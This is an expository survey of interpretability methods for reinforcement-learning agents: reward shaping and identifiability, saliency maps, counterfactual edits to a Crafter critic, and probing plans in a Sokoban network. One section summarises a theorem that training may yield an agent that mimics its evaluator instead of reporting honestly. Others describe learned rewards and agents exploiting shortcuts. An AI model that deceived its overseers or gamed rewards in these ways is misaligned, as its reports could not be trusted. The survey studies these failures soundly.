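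Assuming the wrong β does little harm. If the true β is 10 and the researcher assumes 5, the 87% in C implies a difference of 0.38 instead of 0.19. Every other difference doubles as well, so the inferred reward is twice the true one and ranks all policies in the same order. Assuming the wrong size for the randomness bonus does similarly little harm. If the researcher only wants the best policy, the agent doesn't have to follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, as long as it tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. By contrast, a researcher who assumes a perfectly optimal agent needs the agent to follow that rule exactly.

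None of the three rules tolerates a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities, however slight the error. This is surprising, but the algebra of shaping makes it plausible. Suppose the true discount is 0.9 and somebody uses the inferred reward with a discount of 0.89. Then

r + 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [r + 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is ordinary shaping for the new discount, so it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. The other term is an extra reward of 0.01Φ(s′) for arriving in s′, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. If Φ(A) = 1,000 and the other potentials are 0, the agent gets an extra 10 each time it arrives in A and should stay there forever, even though the same reward perfectly explains an agent with a discount of 0.9 that walks to G.

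These are worst cases. The theorems rule out a guarantee that inference will succeed, but they don't show that it usually fails, since a sensible algorithm would probably not choose a potential of 1,000. Trained agents are also easier to study than people in one respect, because their code specifies the discount and the simulator's dynamics, though not the rule that connects the network's goal, if it has one, to its actions.

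Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that trying to learn both an agent's reward and the rule it uses to choose actions from that reward, using only its behaviour, leads to degenerate answers, even with a preference for simple explanations. For example, an agent that walks straight to G could be a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for entering G, or a perfectly bad planner with a reward of −1 for entering it.

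### When the world model is unknown too

So far, the agent's model of its environment has been correct. If the model could be wrong, many more explanations fit the same behaviour. An agent that keeps pressing "right" may have G as its goal and a correct model of the corridor, or its goal may be to stay in A and its model may have the two actions the wrong way round.

Rawat and Rust treat the policy as a function of the reward, the discount and the transition probabilities that the agent assumes, and they explain why nobody can recover these inputs from the policy without further assumptions. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy consists of 80 free numbers, four for each state, while the inputs include 100 rewards, one for each state and action, and 1,900 free transition probabilities.

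Economists often resolve this ambiguity by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's probabilities match the real ones. Alternatively, if the reward is known, researchers can solve for the agent's model, as P-learning does with Q-values. In Rawat and Rust's example, researchers could estimate professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve because it's safe to assume that the players want to win the game. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead leaves the world model undetermined and examines which actions an agent might take in a new situation under any model that fits its past behaviour.

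Rational expectations are easier to defend for very capable agents. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent that adapts well to every change in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. However, they took the agent's goal as given, so an agent's competence can show what it knows without showing what goal it uses that knowledge to pursue.

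### An impossibility theorem about training

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this gap. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows about facts that its developers can't observe. In one of their examples, developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's verdicts, which are all right during training. Later, the system sees code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. It may report these faults, or it may predict that the engineer would pass the code, and both policies would have earned full marks in training.

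They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both goals in every training situation. CoinRun is such an environment, with the coin and the end of the level as the two goals. The theorem has three premises:

- the training reward depends on an evaluator's best guess about whether an answer is right;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but makes some elsewhere;
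- the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that it may produce any agent that performs optimally in all the training situations.

Training may therefore produce an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than one that is honest. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn to predict them, then every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator, because doing so earns more reward than honesty.

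The honest agent and the simulator can have the same world model. Both may represent the fault in the code, and the simulator also has to represent what the engineer would notice. A researcher who found a representation of the fault in the network's activations would therefore not know which agent they were looking at.

The main theorem is short because it relies mostly on its third premise. If a method may produce any agent that does perfectly in training, and one of those agents is bad, then the method may produce a bad one. Real training methods favour some networks over others that score equally well, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a good or bad agent. I read it as showing that perfect feedback on behaviour isn't enough on its own, so a solution needs something more.

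The formal setting is also idealised. The developers and the agent share one list of variables, the agent's observations are always accurate, and questions can only be about the value of a variable. The result about learnable mistakes further assumes a single decision that affects only the reward.

Developers could add training situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour, provided that the evaluator can still judge them correctly. They could also use a method that selects honest agents by something other than their behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability tools. They also prove that if an agent is capable enough and observes enough to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding truth encourages honesty wherever someone can check the truth.

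### Choosing the simplest equivalent reward

Some researchers accept that many rewards are equivalent and look for the one that is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, start with a reward function produced by a person or an algorithm, and search over potentials Φ for the shaped version that minimises a chosen measure. One measure is the average absolute size of the reward, which is meant to favour sparse rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. They represent the potential as a table or a small neural network and adjust it by gradient descent. A person can then inspect the resulting reward directly or with tools such as saliency maps.

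They tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square. They disguised the reward first with potentials based on the distance to the goal, then with random ones. In both cases, the search recovered a reward close to the original. It also recovered most of a second reward, which favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

The results were worse for rewards that algorithms had learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. After preprocessing, the goal square tended to be somewhat more visible in the rewards learned from comparisons, but these still looked very noisy, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Potential shaping could have removed any differences due only to shaping, so the remaining noise means that the algorithms had learned something that was not equivalent to the true reward. In MountainCar,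 the learned rewards became clearly simpler but kept some noise, whereas shaped versions of the true reward had none after preprocessing.

Searching for the reward function with the smallest average absolute reward doesn't always recover the original. In the corridor, the average over the six possible steps is 0.167 for the original reward and 0.38 for the shaped version in the table. But it is only 0.074 for the version with Φ = V, which has only small penalties for steps to the left. The search would return that version, even though it has three non-zero rewards instead of one, because it minimises the total size of the rewards and not the number of rewarded steps. On a 10 × 10 grid, penalties for every wrong step would add up to much more, which is presumably why the search returned the original reward there.

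Other methods add different assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that fit a given randomised policy, then narrows the set by assuming that the true reward is sparse or has some other simple structure. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state. Fixing the reward at zero for every leftward step in the corridor recovers the original reward exactly. But this method would give the same answer if the shaped reward were the true one, and nobody would notice the error until someone tilted the floor in C. Rawat and Rust warn about such cases, where a model fits the observed behaviour perfectly and still makes wrong predictions.

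Jenner and Gleave need a reward function that they can query, and a trained policy network doesn't come with one. Their method also treats rewards with the same best policies as equivalent, but two such rewards may still train different agents, because shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Testing agents in a changed environment, such as the tilted floor, can also reduce the ambiguity. There, an agent with the original reward would step from C into G, while an agent with the filed rewards would slide to A. They behaved identically before the change, but this one new environment is enough to tell them apart.

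*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed that experimenters change the environment and watch the same agent again, for example by rearranging a maze. In 2021, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that, for rewards that depend on the state and action, an agent's behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the choice of environment matters, using an example where feedback from one of two environments yields a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the other does not.

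If rewards can depend on the state the agent lands in, a reward shaped by a potential has the same best policies as the original reward in every environment with the same discount. Observing the agent in any number of these environments therefore cannot reveal the potential. This ambiguity is harmless for predicting behaviour, but it permanently prevents anyone from reading off exactly what the agent finds rewarding.

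The newest work makes the search more efficient. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let an algorithm choose the next environment. For each candidate, it estimates which parts of the reward would affect the expert's behaviour there, and it picks the candidate that says most about the parts that are still uncertain. They tested it on 100 random mazes, each with 49 states and three goal squares of different worth. With 20 demonstrations, the algorithm did as well as a method that cycled through the mazes did with 100. (The version that achieved this skips an initial round of cycling that the paper's guarantees require. The version with that round caught up after about 60 demonstrations.)

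The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block all three goals, an expert with a bonus for randomness moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

In a separate test, Villin and colleagues inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations in ten environments, some much more alike than others, and used them in 1,000 new ones. The largest loss compared with the best policy was 0.126 for the active method, 0.196 for cycling and 0.244 for a single fixed environment. When the ten environments were all about equally different from one another, the active method barely improved on cycling (0.029 against 0.032), but using a single environment was still much worse, at 0.182. They also prove that if a new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the old ones reveal, some error remains that more demonstrations don't reduce.

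These experiments used small environments, and the expert followed a known formula with a known amount of randomness. A trained network is easier to study than a human expert, since researchers can run it in as many mazes as they can generate. But the method assumes that the agent pursues the same reward competently in every maze. If a network wanders at random in a maze with blocked goals, it may be indifferent between the squares it can reach, or it may never have learned what to do there.

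## Testing an agent by changing what it sees

Watching an agent in many mazes takes many episodes. Researchers can run a faster test by freezing the trained network, changing part of a single input, and comparing the outputs before and after. Unlike probing, this test requires no labels or choice of layer. It works on policies, critics, and learned reward functions.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over an input image to show how strongly each part affects the network's output. The simplest kind uses gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel's brightness. For example, if raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 would raise a critic's estimate from 3.00 to 3.02, the derivative is 2. A single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the pixels, so these maps take little compute. However, they describe only the effects of tiny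 changes, and the changes with the largest effect may not look like anything that happens in the game.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured the effect of a larger and more meaningful change. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time, using the formula

new frame = (1 − M) × original frame + M × blurred copy

where M is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. Blurring a ball makes its position less certain without adding a new object. (A grey square would add edges of its own.) The patch's saliency for the actor is

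S = ½ Σ (change in each action's score)²

where the scores are the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. If blurring a patch changes the scores for "left" and "right" from 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.4 and 0.9, its saliency is ½(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.26. The critic gets a separate map, based on the squared change in its value estimate.

One of their agents played Pong and beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the researchers first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the map showed high saliency on the agent's own paddle and almost none on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves.

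To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert player's next move, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Other agents got random values in those pixels. The two kinds of agent seemed to play alike, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. Among 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, the share who picked the agent without hints as the more robust one rose from 35.5% to 58.1% once they saw the maps. As Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues could verify a map, and they had added the hints themselves.

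### Claims that people draw from the maps

A saliency map can show that a region matters without showing which of its features matter. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty claims proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

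Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own with *counterfactual edits*, which change one feature of the agent's input and hold everything else fixed. They edited the game's state, using versions of Atari games in which they could move any object, and let the game draw the new frame. They did this because a blur changes only the pixels and produces pictures that the game would never draw.

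In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often make a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces around above it and hits many bricks. Saliency is high around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. If this were the reason, the high saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways and found that saliency on the tunnel became weaker in one direction and stronger in the other. Mirroring the wall didn't preserve the pattern either, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle with it. The map therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. (This doesn't prove that the agent never aims at tunnels, because they measured saliency after the edits and not where the agent sent the ball.)

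The results for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, are more damaging. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, set it to random numbers, or kept resetting it to zero. These edits changed the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, so the displayed score did affect its play. But the score's saliency barely changed, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274. The map correctly marked the score as important but was nearly useless for predicting how changing the score would affect the agent.

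Atrey and colleagues' last hypothesis, based on watching the saliency maps, was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the agent. Across 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and saliency was weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which should then be tested in other ways.

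Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) followed this advice in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object. In Breakout, the bricks had about 60% of the saliency for agents trained with two Q-learning methods, DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for agents trained with the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. Three other ways of computing saliency gave the same difference between the algorithms. When the bricks were recoloured, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks, which had little saliency, harmed none of the agents. Here the saliency maps helped predict which agents would fail.

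A correct prediction about behaviour still doesn't confirm that a saliency map reflects the network's internal workings, because nobody knows what those are. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program that reproduces 64 games exactly. Researchers can now test saliency methods on a complex system they understand completely.

### What learned reward functions respond to

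In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied both kinds of map to reward functions, which they expect to be easier to understand than policies. Similarly, a passenger may know that a car will end up at the airport without being able to predict any of the driver's turns.

The researchers trained networks to predict the true reward for each step of an expert's play. In one environment, an 11 × 11 grid, a goal block appears in one of two opposite corners, and the agent earns 1 for moving onto it. The true rule uses the frames before and after the step, because the agent must cover a block that was visible before. But the gradient map showed that the network responded almost entirely to the frame after the step. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut. The agent hides the block by moving onto it, so the network could output 0 whenever a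 goal block is visible and 1 otherwise.

They tested this with handmade frames. With no goal block, the network's output was close to 1. When they put blocks in both corners and moved the agent onto one of them, the output was close to 0, although the true reward was 1. With many blocks, the output was strongly negative. An agent trained on this reward would have an incentive to destroy the goal blocks if it could.

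The network for Seaquest, a submarine game, responded most to the score display. Seaquest updates its score at the same moment it gives the reward, so the network could predict the reward just from a change in the digits. Breakout updates its score one step later, and the map for that game highlighted the ball.

These shortcuts did less harm than one might expect. In a grid with goal blocks in both corners, the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a block and slightly negative otherwise, instead of 1 and 0. Policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a block still gave the highest reward. In Seaquest, removing the score display made the learned reward much noisier. A policy trained on it then scored 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the scores were 712 and 1,746. Removing the feature that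 the learned reward depended on most therefore did not lower its policy's score relative to that of the policy trained on the true reward.

A saliency map of a reward function can highlight changes that don't affect which behaviour is best. Potential shaping, for example, can make the agent's position salient in every cell of a maze. Conversely, swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the function's output but greatly change the agent's behaviour. Michaud and colleagues conclude that reward functions may need their own interpretability methods.

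### Editing the input to a critic

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, used counterfactual edits to find out what a critic had learned about Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Hafner (2021) introduced the game in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Each episode has a new map of 64 × 64 cells, and the player sees only the 9 × 7 cells around it. The player needs food, water and sleep, and starts to lose health when any of them runs out. There are 22 achievements, and many require a particular tool, such as a stone pickaxe to collect iron or an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The player receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for each health point gained and minus 0.1 for each one lost.

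Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent on a faster version of the game from *Craftax* (2024). The agent received a list of what was in each visible cell instead of an image, so the researchers could turn a diamond into stone by changing one entry. They took the critic after 10 billion training steps and recorded 10,000 episodes. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of them.

The researchers choose recorded states and make several edited copies of each. They use the rules of the game to decide which copy should have the highest value, then run the critic on all of them and count how often it values that copy most highly.

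For diamonds, they chose the moment before the agent first collected one, when it was facing the diamond and carrying an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of this state, with the pickaxe kept or removed and the diamonds kept or replaced with stone. The critic passed if its value was higher for the version with both the pickaxe and the diamonds than for each of the other three. They left out 21 states in which the agent was carrying enough materials to make another iron pickaxe, because losing the first one would matter much less.

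In the water test, the researchers set the agent's health to 2 or 9 and its water level to 0 or 9. For each combination, they calculated how much the critic's value rose when water was in view. The increase had to be positive, and largest when the agent had low health and no water. The food test did the same with cows.

| Test | States | The critic passes if | Passed | Random critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
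| Diamond | 3,483 | a diamond with an iron pickaxe has the highest value of four copies | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | 6,567 | iron with a stone pickaxe has the highest value of four copies | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | 1,883 | a ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | 9,473 | water adds most value when health and water level are both low | 82.25% | 23% |
| Food | 9,692 | a cow adds most value when health and food level are both low | 83.24% | 23% |
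| Inventory | 10,000 pairs | a late-game inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late state | 89.1% | 25% |

The last column shows how often a critic that output random numbers would pass each test. The plant test is the easiest by this measure, so the high score on it is less impressive than it looks.

Most failures in the water and food tests came from the comparison between low and high health. In 98.47% of states, water added more value for a thirsty agent than for one that had just drunk, with health at 2 in both cases. But water added more value for a thirsty agent at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of states. The critic's value estimates apparently reflect thirst more reliably than they reflect the combined effect of thirst and poor health.

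Naderi and colleagues also repeated the diamond, iron and plant tests on critics saved throughout training. The results for each achievement were noisy before the agent had ever managed it, and the pass rate rose as the agent began to succeed.

### Why values fall as the agent succeeds

The critic's estimate is high at the start of an episode and then falls quickly. In one episode from the paper, the agent had almost every achievement except the diamond by step 300, and the estimate stayed near zero until the agent found a diamond at step 610. An accurate forecast should follow this pattern, because each achievement is rewarded only once and every success leaves less reward to collect.

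The agent has no memory of earlier steps, so it isn't obvious how the critic can track this. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic used the inventory, since an agent with many tools has usually earned most of the achievements. They took one state from 20% of the way through each episode and one from 80%, and swapped the inventories while leaving the map, health and everything else unchanged. The late-game inventory lowered the value of both states in 89.1% of pairs.

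This rule of thumb sometimes overrides more specific knowledge. The critic usually values a state with stone nearby and a wood pickaxe less than one with stone nearby and no pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. Stone is so common that having some nearby adds little value, while the pickaxe is a sign of progress.

### Why most episodes ended in lava

The agent walked into lava in 69.0% of the recorded episodes. It did so in 78.0% of episodes when it had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it hadn't. This is probably because lava ends the episode without a penalty in this version of the game, whereas an agent that starves loses 0.1 reward for each health point, or 0.9 from full health. Losing health and recovering it also reduces the agent's total discounted reward. With a discount of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 ×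 0.99²⁰, or about −0.018. Once the agent has few achievements left to earn, it may therefore get the most reward by ending the episode.

The states just before the agent entered lava fit this explanation. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of them, but health was still full in 57.2%, so the agent often entered lava before it started losing health. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of the states. These percentages would be stronger evidence if they were compared with the same figures for ordinary late-game states, where the critic's estimates are close to zero anyway.

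The behaviour may depend on a small detail of the software. Hafner describes lava as one way health can reach zero, and explains that dying needs no extra penalty because the reward already penalises lost health. Under that rule, stepping into lava at full health would reduce the reward by 0.9. *Craftax* lists differences from Crafter in creatures and map generation, but the list doesn't mention lava.

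Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. This agent stopped ending episodes by dying in lava and became clearly better at collecting diamonds and eating ripe plants, the two hardest achievements. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to postpone other deaths, because at this discount a loss of 2 in 100 steps counts as only 0.73 now.

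This is better evidence about the cause than the critic's negative estimates, because the researchers changed the reward and the behaviour changed with it. But they trained each agent with only one random seed. They also reduced the learning rate to zero over 10 billion steps for the second agent and over 100 billion for the first, which could account for some of the improvement on the two achievements.

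### Does the critic have a world model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned an implicit world model, and that the diamond test rules out a mere association between diamonds and reward. But a critic could pass that test without connecting diamonds to iron pickaxes. If it added 0.3 for any diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe, it would give the four combinations values of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and pass every time. A stricter test would check whether the pickaxe adds more value when there is a diamond than when there isn't. The water and food tests make comparisons of this kind, so their lower scores may be better evidence.

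A critic could pass even the stricter test by learning only that a diamond and an iron pickaxe together predict a reward of 1 soon. It would not need to represent which action mines the diamond or that the diamond then moves to the inventory, as a world model would. P-learning could not extract this information from the Crafter critic either, because the critic gives one number for each state instead of one for each action. The diamond, iron and plant tests also use only moments when the agent was about to succeed, so they provide little evidence about whether the critic can judge if the agent can reach a distant diamond.

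Edits can also create situations that never occur in play. Removing the iron pickaxe changes the critic's input but not the game's record of achievements, so making a new pickaxe would earn nothing. In training, though, an agent without an iron pickaxe could usually still earn that reward. The critic may therefore be more or less accurate on the edited state than on states from training. Swapping whole inventories produces states even further from normal play.

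Changing the agent's actions and letting the game produce the consequences avoids impossible states. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, did this for a reward function learned in a simulated fire rescue. They paired a stretch of behaviour with an alternative that starts from the same state, and showed the average reward for each. To measure how informative the pairs were, they trained a small neural network on 800 of them as a stand-in for a human reader. Its predictions for new examples correlated with the reward function's true outputs at 0.60 at most, so the pairs left much of the reward function unexplained.

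Another drawback of expected orderings is that researchers can test only the ones they think of. A researcher who tested only stone might conclude that the critic knew nothing about pickaxes. The researchers found the inventory effect by plotting the critic's values over an episode and looking for a pattern. They could also edit any feature they liked, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods to reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

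All the orderings in the Crafter study concern the critic, which doesn't choose the agent's actions. A researcher could test the actor with the same edits, for example by removing the iron pickaxe while the agent faces a diamond and checking whether the agent becomes less likely to try to mine it. If the probability didn't change, the critic's response to pickaxes wouldn't be a reliable way to predict what the agent does.

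## Plans and values inside a Sokoban-playing network

Editing an agent's input can show which features affect its output, but not what the network computes in between. Researchers have traced much of that computation in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. One team used probes to find plans in its activations. Another found the weights that build the plans and argued that this model-free agent had learned its own world model and value function.

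### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have an 8 × 8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The player earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. The player also loses 0.1 per step in one study and 0.01 in the other.

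The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Both studies use DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers that carry activations over from one moment to the next. Before each move, the network makes three passes through all three layers, and each pass is called a *tick*. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board.

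Each layer updates the number on a square by combining the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small table of weights, or *kernel*, everywhere on the board. Information therefore spreads only one square per layer, except through a shortcut that sends averages and maxima across the whole board.

The network learned by an ordinary actor-critic method, without a built-in simulator of the game. Its last layers output a score for each action and the critic's value estimate. It has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the early language model GPT-2 small, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues.

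Even so, DRC agents behave as if they plan. They rival agents that have a learned simulator and a search procedure, and they solve more levels when researchers make them wait a few steps before the first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a DRC agent also gets extra time to compute by pacing in circles, usually near the start of a level. Making that agent wait six steps raised the share of hard levels it solved from 42.8% to 49.7%.

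A collection of good rules of thumb might benefit from extra computation too, so this behaviour doesn't settle whether the network plans.

### Probing every square for a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They trained their own DRC(3,3) agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels of the kind it trained on. They guessed that its plan would be laid out across the board, and defined two facts about each square:

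- *agent approach direction*, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square;
- *box push direction*, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The labels depend on what happens later in the episode, so the researchers assigned them after it ended. Researchers can therefore use an agent's behaviour to label its plans, but not its goals.

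The smallest probes took as input the 32 activations on one square in one layer. With five possible outputs, each probe had 160 parameters, too few to do any planning itself. As a baseline, the researchers trained probes on the raw observation, which encodes the contents of each square as seven numbers. They also tried probes that took a 3 × 3 patch as input.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five answers, and a perfect probe would score 1.

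| Fact | The probe sees | Activations, best layer | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 patch | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of a single square are a poor guide to where a box will go next. The patch baseline is a fairer comparison, and the probes on activations still beat it by a large margin. Moving from one square to a patch also helped the baseline far more than it helped those probes, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

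Bush and colleagues used the same method to test whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions, one for each of the next ten steps. The probes for these actions took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 parameters, but they beat their baseline by only a small margin, so the plan seems to be organised by place rather than by time.

### Watching the plan form

Running the probes after every tick produces a sequence of maps, with an arrow on each square where the network represents a future push. Several chains of arrows grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they join. Computer scientists call this *bidirectional search*. It suits Sokoban well because a level shows where the routes must start and end.

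Some early routes change in later ticks. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have shut the agent out of the rest of the level, but a longer route later replaced this one. In another, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one route moved to a different target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the network evaluating its plan. These are selected examples from handmade levels, so they don't show how often such revisions happen.

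Broader evidence suggests that the plan improves with time. When the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, giving the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows became better predictions of what the agent went on to do.

They also designed levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearby box straight onto its target earns a quick reward but blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of these levels without any extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed two extra steps for 10 squares and three for 14. This is what one would expect from a search that works backwards from the far end. (A simple alarm signal from the far end would also take longer to travel down a longer corridor, so the result fits a search without proving one.)

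### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short option.

The researchers intervened using the probes' weights. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding the list for "never" to a square's activations pushes them towards representing that nothing will happen there. They did this at every step on the squares of the short route. They also added the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had set off along it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random lists of similar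 size.

| Layer | Agent path, trained probe | Agent path, random | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists used as controls often sent the agent the long way round, presumably because almost any strong disturbance on the short path can make the agent avoid it. Their success rates had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's path, so some random lists worked well and others hardly at all. The clearest result is for box routes in layer 3, because the random lists almost always failed there.

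Another experiment is more convincing because it made the agent play better, which seems harder than making it play worse. The researchers took 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra steps of computation. Instead of giving it those steps, they added the arrow that a longer search would have produced, such as one pointing into the corridor. The agent then solved levels that it had always failed.

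Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in DRC agents of other shapes and in a network without recurrent layers. Results were weaker in Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts, where the probes found little trace of the agent approach direction. After some experimentation, the researchers could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they suspect that this only correlates with what the network represents. Their method depends on guessing the right concept in advance, which is unusually easy in Sokoban.

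### Reading plans directly from the channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, labelled all 96 channels of the DRC(3,3) network by hand, without using probes. The network came from the 2024 study and had trained for 2 billion steps.

| Type of channel | Number | What high activation on a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
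| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the *path channels*. Reading the plan from them takes no training. If a box stands on a square where a "box down" channel is active, the plan is to push it down.

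Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. Because the network lays out its plan by place, two boxes that may need to cross the same square in different directions could conflict, and the separate channels prevent this. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one once the agent has made the earlier push.

### How one box gets its route

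Suppose a box stands on open floor, with its target three squares down and three squares to the right. Pushing it down and then right is just as good as pushing it right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues traced what happens in a level like this.

The kernels that process the observation start the plan. They activate both the "down" and "right" channels on the box's square. They also activate "down" on the square just above the target, since a box there would need only one push down, and "right" on the square to the left of the target.

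Then *plan extension kernels* lengthen these fragments. If "down" is active on a square, a forward kernel activates "down" on the square below, where a push down would leave the box. A backward kernel activates it on the square above, where the box could have come from. Other kernels add turns, but more weakly, so paths tend to run straight until signals from walls or targets stop the extension. After a few ticks, both routes connect the box to the target.

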